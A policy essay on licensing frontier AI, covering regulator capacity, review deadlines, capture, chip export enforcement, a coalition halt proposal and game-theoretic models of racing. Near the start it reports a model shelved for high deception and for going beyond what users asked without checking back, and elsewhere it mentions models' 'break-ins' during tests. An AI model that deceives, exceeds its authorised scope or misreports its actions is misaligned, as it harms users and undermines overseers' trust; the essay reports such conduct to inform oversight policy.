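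In August OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and it announced a pause in some of its work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had insisted a few days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. OpenAI says it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

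The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorized scope and reporting its own actions.

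OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A model can therefore be rejected on alignment grounds before release, and the rejection need not delay its developer for years. Comparing a model with its predecessor would also help a regulator. Nobody knows how to define an acceptable amount of deception in the abstract, but examiners can measure whether a new model deceives more often than the last one they approved. Drug regulators similarly ask whether a new treatment is at least as good as an existing one. The risk is that if examiners mistakenly approve a model early on, they will judge later models against it.

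The case is weaker evidence that developers can be left to examine themselves. OpenAI chose the tests and the pass mark, and it could have changed either. It had also just suffered an embarrassing break-in, and a better-behaved version was only weeks away. A company facing a rival's launch and a year's delay might decide differently. In August OpenAI and Anthropic already disagreed about how fast it was safe to go, which is the usual reason to have an outside regulator apply one standard to both.

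### How few examiners there are

In 2024 Congress allowed the Commerce Department to spend up to $10 million on CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. At $250,000 a person, including overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's responsibilities have grown a great deal since then, and its budget may have too. Britain's AISI is the best-funded office of its kind, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office is smaller, with 40 safety staff.

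The FDA's center for drugs had more than 5,000 staff in 2024, and its drug program cost over $2 billion a year. The safety branch of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 7,000 staff and a budget of $1.7 billion. These agencies have much more to do than an AI regulator would, because they also supervise thousands of factories, generic medicines, airlines and repair shops. An AI regulator might deal with ten companies and thirty new models a year. An office of 300 people, at $500,000 per person including computing, would cost $150 million a year, less than a tenth of what the FDA spends on its drug program. Developers could pay for it through application fees, as drug companies do for much of the FDA's work.

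Qualified staff are harder to find than money. Ordinary federal salaries stop at about $200,000, and leading laboratories pay experienced researchers several times that. OpenAI's June blueprint recommended the special hiring rules that Congress created for the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, along with temporary postings for experts from outside government. Temporary postings from industry would fill positions quickly, but some examiners would then be judging their former and future employers.

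Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories already employ specialists whom no company can match. The Institute for Security and Technology cautions that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use their knowledge in model testing do not exist in usable form. But it thinks that with only about five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. That seems right for the first few years, though falling training costs may well increase the number of applicants, which would make private verifiers more attractive.

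### A deadline that favors the developer

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to finish its mandatory evaluation of a new model by a deadline set in law, and it could only recommend precautions. If it missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement would therefore constrain developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with its evaluations. A developer would benefit from slowing CAISI down, by submitting several models at once or answering questions slowly, unless the review clock stopped while it did so. Companies that disliked the evaluations could also lobby for a smaller CAISI budget, which would attract less attention than asking Congress to repeal a safety law.

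OpenAI has a reason for the deadline, since without one officials could block a product by doing nothing, and a developer would suffer for the government's failure to hire enough people. The FDA instead has target dates, which drug companies have paid fees for since 1992. The target is usually ten months for a standard review, but a drug does not go on sale just because the FDA misses it. Even so, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before their target dates later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, presumably because reviewers had hurried.

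An AI law could pause the review deadline while the developer owes information and allow one extension with published reasons. If the deadline then passed, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers while the examination continued. This would put pressure on both sides without letting an unexamined model reach everyone. Anthropic proposed a stricter testing regime in June, modeled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. However, the draft bill it circulated later gave that decision to a court.

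### Eighteen months is a long time

Even a well-designed regulator takes time to set up. Most duties under the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November. At that pace, it would release about four more such models before the duties took effect. The rules might then rely on tests designed for models that nobody uses any more.

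Forecasts of automated AI research make the delay look more serious. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. OpenAI said in September that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Congress passed SAFE AI in June 2027, most of its duties would begin nine months after OpenAI's target. These forecasts could easily be wrong, and the AI Futures Project changed its own sharply within months, but a law is a poor precaution if it is useful only when they are wrong.

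The best reply is that some measures could start early. SAFE AI's emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and CAISI already tests models under agreements with the leading developers. Congress could make those tests compulsory from the first day, using CAISI's existing methods, and leave formal standards and appeals procedures for later. Congress built up drug approval in similar stages. A temporary rule for five or six companies doesn't need a fully established agency, although it would give officials wide discretion while it lasted.

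The same concern applies to the order in which Congress acts. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a federal law could override state rules immediately while the federal tests were still years away, leaving developers with less supervision than before. The institute also notes that the field has no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, the two dangers for which speed matters most. Funding cannot guarantee that researchers will find one within 18 months.

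Examinations themselves take much less time. Commerce and Anthropic resolved the dispute over Fable 5 in 18 days, and OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned launch. A review lasting four to eight weeks would burden the industry but not stop it. An automated researcher may do its most important work before anyone applies to release it, so examining it before internal use matters more than a fast release procedure.

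### Who checks the examiners

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. Examiners of frontier AI depend on developers for access to systems and often for help understanding them. Examiners may also hope to work for a developer one day. A regulator that keeps revising its standards hears most often from whoever knows the technology best, usually the company under examination.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies this argument to embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors governments place inside banks. Gyges answers that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts AI lab employees. METR itself says some of its staff have strong ties of this kind. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Most importantly, Anthropic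 can end METR's access at any time, while a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

METR has shown some independence by calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate in reviews that the company could veto. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also lets METR disclose when Anthropic has redacted material and whether the redactions affect the findings. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of automated research, saying that the material could "accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and readers cannot check it. A government regulator could see the same material in confidence and act on it, which is a considerable advantage over an evaluator that can only publish.

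Outsiders also need their own access because companies describe their accidents as favorably as they can. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test, and played down the idea that the models had misaligned goals. It later retreated from this. Nathan Calvin of Encode included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but argued that it had made many sacrifices for safety, including strict biological safeguards and support for California's SB 53. Even a company that cares about safety can give an unreliable account of its own accidents.

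Aviation shows how examination before approval can fail. The FAA had thousands of safety staff, but it let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that regulators had not properly understood pushed their noses down. The United States grounded the plane only after many other countries had done so, but then kept it grounded for 20 months, and in 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification. Regulatory capture made the FAA worse at its job but did not leave it powerless, and few people concluded that planes should no longer need certification.

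Some protections are fairly simple. The agency can assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund, so that they don't compete to please the developer. It can make examiners wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a body revising binding rules should have to publish its proposals, take comments and give reasons. These steps make it harder for one company to rewrite a standard in private, but they also slow down updates when models change.

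### Are regulators too weak and too slow?

AISI's test of Mythos 5 is evidence against the skeptics, because government examiners found a serious problem while the model was still in use. The institute published its report eight weeks after the model's release, and Anthropic did not replace Mythos 5 until November. This is only one case, and licensing would have required examiners to find the problem before release. Even so, the examiners did better than critics of government competence would have predicted in 2003.

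The shortage of staff is real, but a modest budget and better salaries would fix most of it. Slowness is a serious objection to an 18-month start, but a much weaker one to an examination lasting a few weeks. The three designs can also be combined. Government staff could make the decisions and test for hacking and weapons capabilities, while embedded evaluators with a legal right to be there monitor internal use.

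Ignorance about alignment is harder to fix, because the developers share it. Even a regulator with ten thousand employees could not have given a firm answer where METR gave only a best guess. If the law requires the government to prove danger, examiners will approve models they cannot confirm are safe. If it requires the developer to prove safety, examiners may have to refuse every model above a certain capability until the science improves, which would make licensing a ban on stronger AI.

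## Stopping those who build without permission

A regulator's refusal matters only if someone can stop a developer who ignores it. How hard that is depends mostly on who the developer is. A company with a license has offices, customers and revenue to lose, while a foreign government can turn inspectors away. The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from when somebody first notices the violation, which may be long after it began.

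| Violator | Likely first sign | Who can act | Penalty | Time to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed company that breaks its terms | Evaluators, employees or incident reports | Licensing agency | Fines, new conditions, loss of the license | Hours to days |
| Unlicensed company | Chip orders, power use, hiring or cloud bills | Cloud provider, agency and courts | Closed account, court order, fines, prison | Minutes if it rents chips, weeks if it owns them |
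| Small group with rented or stolen resources | Complaint from a cloud provider or a victim of theft | Cloud provider and police | Closed account, prison | Minutes for rented chips, perhaps never for a copied model |
| State outside the regime | Satellite images, trade records or spies | Other governments | Loss of chip supplies, sanctions, force | Months to years |

### Companies

A licensed company might train a larger model than it declared, or use one internally before the examination ends. Outsiders would struggle to detect either. The regulator would depend on evaluators inside the company, on incident reports and on employees willing to inform, as Hibbard proposed in 2003. Even an honest company's reports can be incomplete. When Anthropic first searched its own records, it missed one of the four break-ins by its models.

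Once the regulator knows that a company is building without permission, it can act fast, because a company with paying customers can't openly defy the government for long. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the June export letter. Fines are a weaker threat. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a hundredth of what it costs to rent the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of turnover would hurt more, but no developer has had to pay it yet.

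Losing a license would cost a company far more than either fine. But by the time an official considers revoking it, hospitals, banks and the government may rely on the company's model, so the official may prefer to negotiate. A regulator therefore needs a penalty between a small fine and a shutdown, such as a temporary ban on new training runs.

American export law already has heavier penalties, including up to twenty years in prison and civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale, but they can take a long time to impose. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, about a year and a half after the sales ended. A penalty that late may deter other companies, but it can't stop a training run.

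An unlicensed company has no license to revoke and may have no product on sale, so under a licensing law the agency would ask a court to halt the project, and prosecutors could charge the executives. Finding the project should be easy as long as frontier training stays expensive. A 100-day training run of 10^26 operations needs 29,000 H100 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. The power company, the chip seller and the construction contractors would all know that a large project was under way.

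A company that rents chips is harder for the public to notice but easier to stop, because the cloud provider can see how much computing it uses and can cut it off in minutes. But the provider may not know who the customer is, since one company can rent chips on behalf of another. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a know-your-customer rule, like banks' identity checks, to enforce even its existing controls. A licensing law would need the same rule, and would also need to require providers to report any customer who rents enough chips to cross the licensing threshold.

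### Small groups

A small group could rent a few hundred chips under a false name or use someone else's account. The provider or the account's owner would often notice, and ordinary laws against fraud and hacking would apply. Training a frontier model from scratch this way is not realistic today. To keep it unrealistic, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), would forbid anyone to keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If training keeps getting six times more efficient each year, a group that started training on 16 H100s in late 2029 would still need more than two years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

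Such a group is more likely to start from a finished model, either by downloading an open-weight model and removing the safeguards or by stealing the parameters of a closed one. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. If the government can't find companies that run these models openly, it is unlikely to find a few people doing so in secret.

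Police can arrest the group after it has done harm, but copies of the model will remain. Licensing can help only earlier, by requiring that models be examined before publication and well secured against theft. The skeptics are right that it cannot help with models that are already public.

### Why chips are the main lever

Building advanced AI takes researchers, data, algorithms, electricity and chips. Researchers can move abroad, data and algorithms are easy to copy, and electricity is widely available. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government that wants to stop a project it can't inspect will usually start with chips.

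The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the vast majority of the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, in only a couple of plants. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

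The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million H100s. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million, equal to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, but those companies depend on TSMC too.

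A country cut off from new chips also falls behind quickly, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a country that had 10 percent of the world's capacity now and could add no more would have less than 1 percent after two years.

### How chips reach China anyway

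The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The aim is to hold back a rival rather than license developers, but these controls are the best available test of whether a government can keep chips from those it wants to stop. The results so far are mixed.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He and Nvidia had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain. In a private interview with House investigators, he had answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he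 did not know or could not recall* (2026). Whatever the reason for those answers, a licensing agency couldn't rely on the largest seller to tell it where all the chips had gone.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The case shows how slowly enforcement can move. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. But the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, seventeen months later, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business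 was lawful.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export-control office, and that the blacklisting then stalled for months. The department acted only after leaks about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive had turned the case into a scandal, so detection was not the main cause of the delay. Senators now want to know what the department knew, and the committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

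The penalty was also fairly mild, since a blacklisted company needs a license to receive American chips but keeps the ones it has. Prosecutors can do more. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Such prosecutions deter individual smugglers, but they usually come after the chips have left the country.

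Chinese companies smuggle American chips, but they can also buy some legally. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse export licenses for certain chips and began judging applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller ships to American customers and requires buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of three million H200s, a more capable successor to the H100, would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

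The other legal route was to rent American chips in a third country. At the hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A rule that took effect on 19 November is intended to stop this. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

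Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a US rule that requires a seller to get a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Running that many chips for 100 days yields about 2.6×10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the rule should cover any rental large enough for frontier training. Linked data centers count as one, so a customer can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among them. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to five countries with a high risk of diversion,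 including Singapore and Malaysia.

Much now depends on whether sellers and data centers find out who their customers are, and past experience is not encouraging. Since November 2023, American law has required a license to sell advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. Two and a half years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still found it necessary to explain this to exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

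Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington stopped the smuggling, policed remote access and canceled the licenses for H200s, American computing capacity in 2027 would be twelve times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. If American capacity is the same in both cases, Chinese companies would lose about half of their computing power. Two of the three routes were legal because Washington had permitted them or had not yet closed them, and as for smuggling, officials knew about Megaspeed for two years. This is better evidence of the government's willingness to enforce the controls than of its ability to do so, and a licensing agency would face the same lobbying.

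### What a holdout could do with one large site

In November, Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing power at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how researchers can measure a site they have never visited. The researchers bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. From the number and size of the units, they worked out how much heat the buildings could shed, and so how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fans and water vapor above a cooling tower suggested that the site was running. The researchers then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips were probably there.

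Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also estimates that Horinger has cost about $6.4 billion and should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A holdout state evidently can't hide a project this large, although satellite images don't reveal whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers.

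The 7 percent figure suggests that Horinger would fall far behind in a race, since it would need almost four years to repeat a 100-day training run on all of Colossus 2. But it might still be able to train a dangerous model. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 81,000 H100s perform about 2.8×10^26 operations in 100 days, nearly three times the 10^26 operations above which California law counts a model as a frontier model. Even the low end of the estimate gives more than 10^26. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real figure is probably lower, and the site has other customers. Still, a government that gave its developers a single site like Horinger would have enough chips to build a model close to the current frontier, if it also had the algorithms.

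China has many other sites, but only a few are as large. Other countries would find it harder to build even one. They can't turn to Huawei for chips. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had shelved its plans to sell them worldwide because demand at home exceeded supply.

### A coalition without every country

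Unlike Yudkowsky in 2008, the MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a halt doesn't need unanimity. Its proposal is stricter than licensing, but a coalition of licensing states could use the same methods against outsiders.

The founding members would be the United States and China, along with countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands that control important parts of the chip supply chain. They would stop selling AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. They would also gather their own chips into monitored sites so that non-members couldn't rent them. Non-members could keep the chips they already had, but those would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

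Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while those who gave it up could take paid jobs in safer work. MIRI includes this step because few people can advance frontier AI, and a handful of them could make a large difference to a country with a weak program.

The coalition would also attract members by offering them access to supervised computing for useful applications and helping poorer countries with the costs. Members would refuse to import AI services from countries that stayed out, which would prevent those countries' companies from undercutting firms that had to follow the rules. If this didn't work, members would impose trade sanctions and visa bans.

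The last steps apply to anyone who is credibly moving toward superintelligence, whether or not they have joined the coalition. The coalition would first use sanctions, then cyber operations against the project, and then seize or disable its hardware, or in extreme cases destroy it. A member that wanted to leave would have twelve months to help neutralize its large chip clusters, and could face the same measures afterwards if it raced toward superintelligence.

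The first step is well supported as long as China belongs to the coalition. No country outside it could make advanced chips, and MIRI's draft agreement estimates that the next closest developer would need a couple of years to reach where the United States and China are now. That is long enough to notice a project and pressure its government.

The evidence for sanctions is weaker. MIRI cites North Korea, which suffered crippling sanctions after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea now has nuclear weapons, so the example mostly shows that a determined government will accept poverty to get them. Sanctions may work better against countries whose companies want AI for profit, since those companies need foreign customers.

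A coalition of licensing states could let its members keep building and selling approved frontier models, so they would give up less by joining than members of MIRI's coalition would. But outsiders would be harder to restrain, because members would go on producing more chips, better algorithms and more capable models for others to copy or steal.

### Cheaper training, Chinese chips and the risk of war

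MIRI's team admits that progress in algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take a state with few chips many years. That seems optimistic, because at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a state would need less than a two-hundredth of the chips to get the same result after three years. MIRI can answer that this progress comes largely from the laboratories its agreement would restrict, so a lone holdout would improve more slowly.

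That answer doesn't help a licensing regime, because the leading laboratories would continue their research. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A holdout could do the same with any licensed model it could reach over the internet. Chip controls would therefore restrain holdouts only temporarily. MIRI itself warns that the plan becomes harder to carry out the longer governments wait.

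Chinese chip production matters a great deal, but only if China stays outside the coalition. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, and has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

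These figures again suggest that chip controls can keep China well behind the United States, but can't keep it below a fixed level of capability for long. One percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly three more sites like Horinger. The outlook is also uncertain. Rhodium Group forecasts that with strict enforcement, American capacity in 2030 would be seventeen times China's if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only five times if it grew fast.

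The most serious objection to MIRI's plan concerns the use of force. Attacks on nuclear programs have a mixed record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then pursued a larger secret program. Israel and the United States have repeatedly sabotaged or bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which delayed the program but did not end it.

A data center is in some ways an easier target, because it is large, fragile and slow to replace. But the attackers would need to know what it was being used for. The high end of Epoch AI's careful estimate for Horinger is four times the low end, and the estimate can't be used to tell whether a site is running a forbidden training run or a busy chatbot. The attackers could be wrong, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

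Attacking a nuclear power such as Russia could start a war that killed more people than most AI accidents would. MIRI accepts this kind of risk because it thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. A government that considered the danger smaller or more distant would hesitate to attack, and a holdout that expected this would have less reason to stop. MIRI also points out that other countries may abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop a rival's project.

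If China were the holdout, the plan would fail in its current form. The coalition would lose one of its two leading members, and using force would mean attacking a nuclear power with one of the world's largest armies. An attack would also endanger Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that the coalition's advantage depends on.

### Can violators be stopped?

At current prices, governments can find and stop companies that train frontier models without permission. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips and as much power as a town, and the company behind it has executives whom a court can send to prison. The Megaspeed case suggests that officials are more likely to know about a violation and do nothing than to miss it. A licensing law could reduce that risk by setting deadlines for the agency to act on evidence and by letting courts or other officials step in when it doesn't.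 Enforcement will get harder as training gets cheaper, and a regime that starts in 2029 will have many more potential violators to watch than one that starts in 2027.

The premise is mostly right for small groups once a dangerous model has escaped or its developer has published it. But these groups can't yet build such a model themselves, so the regulator can still prevent much of the harm by controlling release and security at the companies that can.

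Most states would struggle to defy a coalition that included both the United States and China, because they would have nowhere to buy enough chips. China, however, could defy an American-led coalition indefinitely. Export controls might keep its best models months or years behind American ones, giving American regulators time to examine their own developers' systems, but no penalty short of war could force China to adopt licensing.

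## Whether rival states would agree to restraint

A licensing regime that includes China therefore needs China's consent. Many skeptics think no great power would consent. They expect the state with the most powerful AI to dominate the others, and conclude that every government will race to build it, regardless of what it has promised. Whether that follows depends on what each government thinks it would gain and risk. A simple game-theory model can make those assumptions explicit.

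### A game with two states

Two states each choose whether to show restraint, by licensing developers and refusing systems that examiners cannot clear, or to race, by building as fast as possible. Suppose at first that AI cannot cause a catastrophe. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both race and get 1, although both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who raise the race objection usually assume that states face one.

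Suppose racing can cause a catastrophe, which leaves both states with a payoff of −10 no matter who caused it. If a lone racer causes one with probability p, its expected payoff is 4(1 − p) − 10p, or 4 − 14p. Mutual restraint still yields 3. So once p exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent, a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

A state that holds back while its rival races still faces the danger. If p is 10 percent, its expected payoff is −1. Whether it should race too depends on how much a second racer would add to the danger.

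| The state's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1 |
| Race, if two racers also face a 10% risk | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| Race, if two racers face a 20% risk | 2.6 | −1.2 |

If a second racer adds no danger, racing is still the best reply to racing, because −0.1 is better than −1. But restraint is now the best reply to restraint, so each state's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to restrain itself. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but may each leave to chase a hare. If t is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected payoff is 3t − (1 − t) from restraint and 2.6t − 0.1(1 − t) from racing. Restraint is better once t exceeds about 69 percent. If the risk is 20 percent, whether one state races or both do, that threshold falls to about 31 percent.

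If a second racer instead doubles the risk from 10 to 20 percent, racing against a racing rival yields −1.2. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other. If the risk from a lone racer is 10 percent, restraint becomes the better choice in every case once the risk from two racers exceeds about 18 percent.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. If the loss from it is 100 instead of 10, a state that trusts its rival should restrain itself once the risk from racing alone passes 1 percent.

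Restraint also depends on both governments seeing the same danger. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent will race whatever its rival does. The rival may put the risk at 20 percent and consider the race reckless, but still join unless it thinks that doing so would add a lot of danger.

The payoff of 0 for restraining alone is probably too low for a state that is ahead. MIRI's draft agreement against superintelligence estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would take around six months to catch up. A license that delayed each release by four to eight weeks would preserve most of that lead. If the United States could expect 2 instead of 0 without a catastrophe, restraining alone at a 10 percent risk would yield 0.8, much better than joining the race. China, which is behind, could not count on the same result.

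The game also has only one round, whereas real governments can watch each other and start racing again if a rival cheats. This makes restraint less risky, as long as they notice the cheating in time.

### What published models add

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more general model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. The danger grows as more teams join and as each team fears a rival's victory more. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take less care. That result is awkward for governments that want to exchange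 information about their AI systems, although the teams in the model cannot make agreements or inspect one another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in any state's interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs in three steps. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters.

| Step in the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
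|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first step in the paper's argument is that a state could make AI do what its developers intend and still face a catastrophe. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power, or a state that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. This loss of time is the paper's best reason to think that a second racer adds danger. The reason is weaker if the rival is already setting the pace, because a second racer may then do little to speed up development.

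The second step concerns whether the first state to reach some level of AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. Supporters of racing often assume it would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state may need to be many generations ahead, and that rivals can prevent such a lead by stealing models, copying them through their public interfaces or sabotaging data centers. If that is right, losing the race is also less bad than people fear, so being the only state to restrain itself should be worth more than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave that value at 0, which makes their case look weaker than it is.

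The argument depends mostly on the third step. With the payoffs in the third row, racing is still at least as good as restraint. Both yield 3 if the rival restrains, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Restraint becomes the better reply to restraint only when the value of cooperation is raised from 3 to 5. The argument for the higher value is that states could work together on safety methods, preventing misuse and checking compliance. Those benefits are plausible, but they exist only if rivals can make an agreement work, which skeptics doubt.

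Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider the case unrealistic because a state's own behavior affects what its rival does. In 2025 they thought no race to human-level AI had begun, since governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. Trump's promise to the United Nations in September 2026 to keep the American lead weakens that reassurance, because they expected such statements to push a rival into racing.

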